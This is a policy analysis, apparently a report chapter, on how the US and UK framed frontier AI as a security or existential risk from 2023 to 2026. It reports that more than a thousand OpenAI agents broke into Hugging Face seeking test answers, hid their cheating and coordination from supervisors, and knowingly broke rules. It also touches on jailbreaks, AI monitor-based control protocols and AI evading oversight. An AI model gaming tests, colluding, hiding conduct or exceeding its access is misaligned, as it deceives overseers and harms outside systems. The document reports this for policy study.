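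The framework was narrower than Romney's remark. Its text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. It would have applied only to future models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold the senators borrowed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Oversight would have had three stages.

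1. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
2. Developers would notify the overseer before they trained a frontier model. They would also build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft.
3. Developers would need a licence before release. A low-risk model could go out as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

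In all four cases the senators were mainly worried that terrorists, hostile governments or others might use AI as a weapon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about loss of control, welcomed the framework but objected to this focus on misuse. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that systems people cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The objection is a good one, because the overseer could have considered only the four listed dangers when it granted a licence. A model that resisted being switched off might therefore have passed as long as it was no help with weapons. The overseer could have done no more than report the new problem to Congress.

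In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They added radiological weapons to the list of dangers and weakened the licence. The bill would have given a new office in the Commerce Department 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office.

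The sponsors thus put both security claims into one bill, which aimed to protect the public from weapons made with AI and to keep American companies ahead of foreign ones. Its title mentions only the second aim. Brad Carson, who supported the bill as president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it the first comprehensive legislation he had seen on "the existential risks posed by AI". The sponsors described the risks as "extreme" and "catastrophic", which fits the bill's contents better. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

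Most of Congress had been less interested. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, spent months on briefings with executives, experts and campaigners before he issued a bipartisan road map for AI legislation in May 2024. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once, to note that some participants in one briefing were worried and others more optimistic. IBM's chief privacy officer had told a Schumer briefing that AI was not an existential risk and needed no licensing system. IBM wanted the courts to hold companies liable for harm instead. Its view of the danger suited its business, because it favoured open-source AI, which a licensing system might have restricted.

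Romney complained to Roll Call that no regulation yet restricted the uses of AI that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". This wording lists human extinction alongside ordinary health hazards. It made it easier for senators to agree, but it also let them legislate without deciding how likely extinction was.

### Competition as a security aim

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term. Three weeks later, at an international summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the future of AI would be won "by building" things such as power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

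The administration set out the race argument in full that July. In a statement at the front of The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls it "a national security imperative" for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's first lines, quoted in Asia Times, give the reason: whoever "has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. The plan compares the contest with the space race.

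These are reasons to want the lead, but they do not show how much danger the country would be in if it came second. The space race is an odd comparison for judging that danger, since the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and remained a superpower for another two decades. How much a small military advantage in AI would matter depends on what the leading systems can do and how quickly the other side catches up. Judging the race argument requires estimating both, just as judging the extinction warning requires estimating the chance that people lose control of AI.

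Making dominance a national security aim also shifts the burden of justification to those who want to slow AI development. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that an administration that treats technological primacy as a security imperative can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. People who propose safety tests then have to answer the charge that the tests would help China before anyone asks whether they would work.

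The plan still provided for testing. The summary in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity measures among the plan's contents. These measures address much the same dangers that concerned the senators in 2024. Not every Republican accepted that testing should be optional. In September 2025 Hawley introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee.

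### The order of June 2026

Trump did not issue a fuller AI order of his own until 2 June 2026. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he praises the industry and the removal of "overly burdensome regulation", but concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The order gives most of the work to security bodies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the test is classified.

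Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on crosses the threshold. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners. The process is voluntary, and Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

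The senators in 2024 based their threshold on the computing power used to make a model, which a developer can calculate in advance. The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, which is closer to the actual danger, but the test is secret, so outsiders cannot check it. The order also covers only hacking, down from five dangers in the senators' bill, and has no provision for models that act against their own developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging "attack vector", a route that attackers can use.

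Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about the clause against licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still builds the "scaffolding" for a compulsory system, because it will give regulators the way to measure when a model becomes dangerous that such a system would need. Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that the clause conceded nothing, because the president could not lawfully have required licences without a new act of Congress or an existing law to rely on, and the order invoked no such law.

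### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used existing export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

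American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. A Harvard Law Review blog essay explains why this fits a chatbot badly. The answers a foreign user might get do not exist until the user asks for them, and the department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. A listing that covered the models themselves would have provided a stronger legal basis. Biden's officials had planned such a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Trump's officials rescinded the rule in May 2025.

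Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The government had not run a formal test or announced a threshold, and it acted after customers had begun using the model. It was also on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

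On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary "in name only". The think tank leans Democratic, but two companies had by then limited their best products because the government wanted them to, which supports its description.

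Removing a product from the market for nearly three weeks, without a new law or a public test, is closer to the exceptional measures described in securitization theory than anything Australia or the United States has done about climate change. But officials stretched an existing export rule to do it, and no minister or president had first persuaded an audience that national survival was at stake.

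### The laboratory heads ask for a slower pace

Later that summer the argument moved from hacking to loss of control, mainly because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. More than a thousand agents took part. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they were looking for answers to a test and tried to hide their cheating and coordination, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

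On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development because of the attack by OpenAI's agents and "AI’s growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and, without guardrails, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, made a similar call.

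Amodei's warning is more useful than the 2023 statement on extinction because it includes a mechanism and a date, so people will be able to tell whether he was right. It is also a smaller claim. A swarm that took over the internet would be a disaster, perhaps a catastrophic one, but people could probably recover. Eleven days later, Amodei told the Security Council that the danger could grow beyond that, but his forecast for the coming year was only about the internet.

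The laboratory heads also accept part of the race argument. According to a March press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. In September Altman asked the government for help with "international coordination". They see the race as a reason to negotiate, while the administration sees it as a reason to go faster.

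Their motives are open to question. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, notes that a licensing law would most burden companies that give their models away, and that LeCun champions such models. So people on both sides had business reasons for their positions. The executives' warnings deserve most weight when they rest on incidents like the July break-in, which happened regardless of what the executives stood to gain.

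### Trump's posts of 14 September

Trump answered on Monday in six posts on his network, Truth Social. In one, which ABC News quotes, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX". In another he called it "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam". He said that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

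These posts contain very little about whether AI systems can escape control. Trump described robots marching into American cities, a much easier claim to dismiss than Amodei's forecast about the internet. He did not address the July break-in, which had already happened and did not require robots. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, had already attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, Axios reported. But even if rich donors had paid for every warning, the warnings could still be true.

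Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to cast suspicion on the executives, but if he is right about the effect of the rules, their request is a reason to think they are sincere, because it would hurt them. To justify his suspicion, he would have to argue, as LeCun did, that regulation would hurt their competitors more. Share prices fell that Monday as investors considered a slower build-out of data centres, so the executives' request put at least some money at risk.

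Trump treated AI much as his 2025 National Security Strategy had treated climate change. In both cases, he dismissed the danger as a hoax and claimed that the proposed remedy would weaken the country and please China, without offering evidence about the danger itself.

### How one administration can do both

Calling AI takeover a hoax in September is mostly consistent with forcing a company to withdraw its AI models in June, because the first concerns existential risk and the second concerns security risk.

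The powers the government used let officials restrict an export on national security grounds, for example because a foreign hacker or army might use the product, even if it poses no threat to humanity. A person can consistently believe that Fable 5 would help foreign hackers and that it will never take over the world. AI is a security risk in the United States by the definition used here, because the June order gives duties to the NSA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, but the president rejects the claim that it is an existential one.

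The two labels also lead to different demands. If AI endangers humanity, American companies are part of the danger, and the remedy has to bind all of them, probably along with their Chinese competitors. That would require laws, and perhaps a treaty that limited the president as well. But the president can deal with companies one at a time if the danger is that the wrong people get hold of a powerful American product. Trump was offering his own discretion as the alternative to regulation when he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

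The administration's position is still inconsistent in one respect. If any slowdown helps China, then so did taking a leading US company's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. Stratfor uses the administration's own race argument against its controls when it warns about Chinese competitors. A government could reasonably answer that a short delay in a few dangerous cases does less harm than a general slowdown, but it would then have accepted that safety can sometimes take priority over speed, which leaves open who decides when it should and by what test.

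Trump's officials have treated AI partly as they treated climate change. At the Pentagon, they stopped using the term "climate change" but kept the work that protects bases from storms. In AI policy, they have likewise kept working on a specific hazard, hacking, and dropped the broad one. But the AI work has grown under Trump, while most of the climate work has ended.

### What the intelligence agencies have published

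The American intelligence agencies give their public view in the annual threat assessment. Klippenstein, a journalist sceptical of extinction warnings, found only three passages on the dangers of AI in the 2026 edition, none of which mentions extinction or superintelligence. In these passages, the agencies predict that AI and quantum computing will have "a significant impact on national security". They call for "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before some applications come into wide use. They also state that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines".

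Klippenstein concludes that the agencies see AI as a magnifier of existing threats, or what this report calls a threat multiplier. That describes another of his sources, a Department of Homeland Security assessment from autumn 2024, better than it describes the 2026 assessment. The 2024 assessment lists disinformation, hacking and financial crime, radicalization, the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, and attacks on AI systems themselves. All but the last existed before modern AI. But two of the three passages in the 2026 assessment are about keeping machines under human control, which is not an existing threat that AI magnifies. The agencies mention loss of control briefly and mildly, without estimating its likelihood.

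He also cites a study by RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon. In 2022 Congress required the government to examine dangers that might end civilization within thirty years, and RAND did part of this work for the Department of Homeland Security. Its researchers described AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to existing problems, and thought that this "does not require the development of superintelligent or supercapable AI". On this view, harm could come sooner and by simpler means, though this does not rule out more extreme dangers later.

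None of this is strong evidence against the extinction warning. The annual assessment came out in March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the other two documents are from 2024. The assessment's contents also depend partly on what the director of national intelligence wants to include, as its omission of climate change showed. But the agencies have not publicly endorsed the extinction warning, so politicians who give it cannot cite them in support, whereas advocates of climate security could after the 2021 intelligence estimate.

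### China's security minister

China also describes AI as a security risk. On 13 September, the day before Trump's posts, its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that AI endangered China's national security because foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. According to RTL Today, he called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their advanced hacking abilities.

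Chen's claim has nearly the same form as Trump's, since each man wants to protect his own state and names the other side's AI, or its lead in AI, as the threat. Chen's emphasis on social order is typical of Chinese AI policy. He and the American officials who restricted Mythos in June were worried about the same family of models. The officials feared that foreigners would get access to it, while Chen feared what Americans could do with it.

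Chen's article supports the race argument in one respect, since it confirms that a senior Chinese official sees AI as a contest between states. It also shows a drawback of winning, because an American lead in hacking models gives his ministry a reason to ask for more resources, which American officials can then cite as a reason to speed up. This cycle can continue even if both governments judge each other correctly.

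### A bill to ban superintelligence

The strongest opponent in Congress of the race argument is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt AI data centre construction "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. On 3 September, after the Hugging Face attack became public, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They formally unveiled it on 23 September, the day the Security Council met on the same subject.

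*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide and help enforce the ban abroad through export controls, which the administration favours for the opposite purpose.

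Sanders and Casar propose measures roughly in proportion to the danger they see, which is that a technology could end human control of the future. Australia's senators, by contrast, called climate change existential in 2018 and asked for a planning document. Sanders and Casar also try to hold the companies to their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its technology, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments. As evidence of danger, the sponsors cite the July incident, the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to discover it, and other cases in which the companies' models had hacked into outside systems.

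The bill's weakest point is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines the term to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition requires only that a system match human ability, while most people would take "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond it. Models already on sale can arguably match human performance in many fields.

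*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, presses this point. By the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors could reply that this is why they want to act now. But they would then need to defend the bill as a ban on some existing products, as well as on a future danger, to the companies and customers who rely on those products.

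Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Giving up those benefits would be a real loss if the danger is small, but it might still be justified if the danger is as large as Sanders thinks. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the danger is, and neither side gives a number.

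### The "national emergency" speech and the new Congress

On 2 December 2026, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" that demanded immediate action. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said the technology threatened the "very future existence of the human race". Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (2026) describes his political strategy as centred on human survival. He also spoke of lost jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, serious problems that would exist even if AI could never escape human control.

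Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that the National Emergencies Act gives only the president the power to declare a national emergency, which has specific legal effects. Senator Sanders's declaration therefore had no legal effect, and no vote followed his speech. In securitization theory, he made a securitizing move without the authority to complete it. Trump has that authority but rejects the premise that AI is a national emergency.

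Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders acknowledged some of the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This argument is more careful than the word "emergency" suggests, because it requires only that the danger be plausible and large. But someone who fears Chinese dominance could use the same reasoning to argue that the country should speed up AI development.

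The public seems more receptive than Congress has been. A Politico poll found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Giella. This is evidence that people are open to the warning, but not that the warning is correct. In November voters also passed 46 of 47 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message", but it is less clear than that because many people oppose data centres for their electricity use or because they don't want one nearby. Sanders has found common cause on the issue with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

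Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January 2027. It has not advanced since September, when it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he will not chair. If both houses passed it, it would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs. Jim Himes, who is set to lead the House Intelligence Committee, has promised to continue its inquiries after Republicans shut the committee out of closed-door interviews with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang agrees with Trump that there is too much alarm about AI.

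## The United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

Since 2023, British ministers have changed their vocabulary for AI from "safety" to "security" and, recently, to "human control". Throughout that time, the same government body has tested frontier AI models and studied how people might lose control of them. Britain is therefore a good place to see how much a new label changes the work itself. Parliament declared a climate emergency in 2019, while officials classed climate change as one of the country's slow-moving risks.

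### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a speech the week before, he had quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the summit's declaration.

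The strongest warning in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is that the most significant capabilities of frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such harm is. It refers to loss of control diplomatically, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear, and "security" appears only in "food security" and "cybersecurity".

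The promises were just as cautious. The signatories resolved to study the risks together, to build policies that "may differ based on national circumstances", and to meet again in 2024. This weak wording probably allowed both the United States and China to sign. Still, governments had now accepted, as scientists and executives had before them, that AI might do catastrophic harm without anyone intending it, and the UN Security Council has never adopted a comparable statement.

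Sunak's government went further than the declaration by asking Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, and by launching the AI Safety Institute to test models itself. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said later, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Security was therefore part of the institute's work from the start, even though its name mentioned only safety.

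### How the Lords measured a catastrophe

Three months after the summit, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, reported on large language models. The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses. At the first hearing, its chair, Baroness Stowell, said they would look at the next three years and at "the here and now" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

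The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) attached numbers to its terms, which the Bletchley signatories had avoided doing. The committee took the numbers from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that might hit the country.

| Risk level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | £ millions |
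| Limited | 9–40 | £ tens of millions |
| Moderate | 41–200 | £ hundreds of millions |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | £ billions |
| Catastrophic | more than 1,000 | £ tens of billions |

The scale has no upper limit, so an accident that killed 1,001 people and a plague that killed half the country would both count as catastrophic. The threshold is much lower than most readers of the Bletchley Declaration would imagine, so the word conveys little without a definition. The committee put existential risk in a separate category, "posing a global threat to human life".

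The committee expected minor to moderate harm over the following three years. It made the threat multiplier claim in other words, describing language models as a "force multiplier" for people who already meant harm, such as hackers, terrorists, makers of child abuse images and spreaders of disinformation.

The committee thought a catastrophe unlikely in that period but would not rule one out. It described three ways one might happen: a model helps somebody release a biological or chemical agent, hackers obtain far more destructive tools, or a model fails suddenly while running part of the water or power supply. The members worried most that nobody would see it coming. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that experts knew the warning signs of a pandemic but had not spelled out any for the worst AI risks. The committee called this an "intelligence blind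 spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish the likely pathways to catastrophe and the signs to watch for. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, because relying on a few companies' voluntary promises "would be naïve".

### Seven paragraphs out of 259

The committee devoted seven paragraphs to existential risk. In its basic scenario, people gradually hand power to systems they don't understand, for economic or military advantage, until they can no longer take it back. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no "strong existential risk from large language models". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought these models were not enough on their own to pose such a risk, since they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to overcome this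 limitation.

The committee concluded from this evidence that the chance was "non-zero", that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years, and that they were "highly likely" not to within ten. In its summary, the committee reduced this to a judgement that existential concerns were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

The two passages are hard to reconcile. British intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "almost certain" means a probability of 95 percent or more and "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent. If the committee used the words that way, it left a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would threaten all human life within a decade, which would make AI about the most urgent problem any government has. The members surely meant a much smaller chance, since they also called it "remote". If so, they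 should have used a different phrase, and readers cannot tell what probability they had in mind.

Russell's point about planning is also dated. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents pursued their attack on Hugging Face for five days. That falls far short of a plan to overcome human resistance, but it goes beyond what the 2023 witnesses had seen a model do.

The Lords debated the report in November 2024, in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. The sharpest critic was Lord Strasburger (2024), a Liberal Democrat, who said that the committee had not taken existential risk very seriously because only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs dealt with it. He objected above all to the sentence "we hope concerns about existential risk will decline". He was "not happy to rely on hope", because with an existential risk "we do not get a second chance". He borrowed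 an argument from Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, that a potentially devastating event justifies a substantial insurance premium even if it is improbable, as with fire insurance on a house. He asked the minister what the government was doing about the specific risk, "albeit a small one", of AI wiping out humanity.

Strasburger is right to object to the committee's hope that people will worry less. A committee can report that a danger is small or that it doesn't know, but such a hope is not a finding. His paragraph count is weaker evidence, since an inquiry limited to three years had little reason to dwell on a danger it placed more than ten years away. He also told the House about the three-year judgement but left out the ten-year one, which made the committee look more complacent than it was. His insurance analogy supports taking some precautions against AI but doesn't show how many, because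 homeowners can compare the premium with the known frequency of house fires and nobody has such figures for AI. The mandatory tests that the committee wanted would have been a reasonable first precaution.

### The Commons committee and a promised law

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of the elected House of Commons had begun earlier. Its interim report of August 2023 listed twelve challenges for anyone governing AI, from bias and copyright to an "existential challenge". The MPs reasoned that if AI might be a major threat to human life, its governance should protect national security. In one sentence, they moved from a threat to humanity to the security of a single state, much as Australia's senators had done with climate change. In its final report, in May 2024, the committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and the companies'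 voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

The Labour government that followed went further than the MPs had asked in its reply, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 10 January 2025 as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Ministers agreed that AI needed its own law. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), they promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. They also pointed to a Central AI Risk Function, a team in the technology department that helps other departments reduce AI risks.

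Parliament has not passed the law, and a House of Lords Library briefing traces how the government backed away from it. In March 2025, a minister was still refining the proposals and would consult "in due course". By June, ministers reportedly preferred a more comprehensive bill in a later session. In December, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one big bill. In 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that the government wanted international agreement before a dedicated British law.

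### A new name for the institute

On 14 February 2025, five weeks after the reply to the Commons, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which dealt mainly with inclusion and sustainability. The word "safety" had just fallen out of favour in Washington, and the timing suggests that this may have influenced the new name, though Kyle gave other reasons.

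The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

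Kyle presented the renaming as a change, but said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff "have always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said its focus had been on security "from the start".

They were right about weapons and hacking, as the founding document shows, but wrong about bias. A senior official had told the Lords inquiry that the institute would examine "societal harms" and bring in professional ethicists, and the Lords had asked it to develop ways of detecting and reducing such harms. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted a critic who complained that the government had cut out risks it had "previously committed to tackling" through the institute. Kyle answered,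 in a letter to the chair of the Commons committee, that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. That may be true, but those programmes did not include the government's main team of AI testers.

The new remit is also only partly consistent with the Lords' advice. In 2024 the committee complained that ministers were too preoccupied with high-stakes safety and asked for more attention to immediate harms. Kyle added crime, which is an immediate harm, but removed discrimination, the immediate harm least connected with security.

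### Whether the work on loss of control ended

The government still treated loss of control as a risk after it dropped the word "safety", although the announcement does not mention it. Ten days after the announcement, in his letter to the Commons, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, and that "we cannot afford to ignore them".

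The institute's later work is better evidence than the letter. The House of Lords Library describes two teams that were working on the problem after the renaming. The control team designs arrangements that should keep an AI system under control even if it tries to undermine its overseers. In one, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour and a person examines it. The alignment team funds research into training systems to do what people intend, preferably by methods that need little human supervision and so still work as models become more capable. The government also commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control emergency. RAND's July 2025 report recommended a shared definition of such an event, criteria for detecting one and plans for rapid containment. In December 2025 the institute reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

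The research continued, and the subject, if anything, became more central to the security establishment. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, included in his annual threat update the possibility of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm. The American agencies' assessment five months later covered the same problem in a few mildly worded lines.

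The security label does have a drawback for outsiders. The AI Security Institute says its research agenda will not cover details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning research that could serve weapons as well as medicine. There are good reasons not to publish tests of how well a model helps to make a pathogen, but the public then has to take the results on trust, as Australians do with their government's secret climate assessment.

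### Ministers under questioning in 2026

On 20 May 2026 an MP told Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, that leading scientists were warning of "existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats", and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. According to a transcript on Westminster Brief, Narayan responded by listing existing rules on how people use AI, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and the institute's work. None of the rules he named was written for a system that escapes its developers' control, and he did not say whether he thought the risk existed. Anneliese Dodds, from his own party, pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that the law already covered some of those images and that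 conversations on further policy were continuing.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee then asked the government whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident". In September, after researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally". A parliamentarian writing in PoliticsHome announced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI on British soil, arguing that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right", dangerous even to the country that built it. This is an existential claim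 in the language of national security, and it is more logically consistent than most because it explains why a state could not make itself safer by building superintelligent AI first.

Narayan gave his fullest view at the Labour Party conference that month, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. He said that when people inside the laboratories say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously", and he called testing "good but clearly insufficient". But he was much more focused on hacking and on biological and chemical risks. He was concerned about models that go beyond what people ask of them, yet thought the "logical loops you have to jump through" to reach an existential outcome were "quite significant and severe".

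This is a respectable position, and clearer than anything Narayan had told the Commons in May. If an outcome depends on five independent steps, each with an even chance, its chance is about 3 percent, which would still be worrying if that were the right figure. But Narayan did not say which steps he doubted. The July attack bears on the early ones, since agents had by then escaped a test environment and done damage outside it. His doubts would have to rest on later steps, such as whether people could still shut such a system down.

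### Burnham's line in the sand

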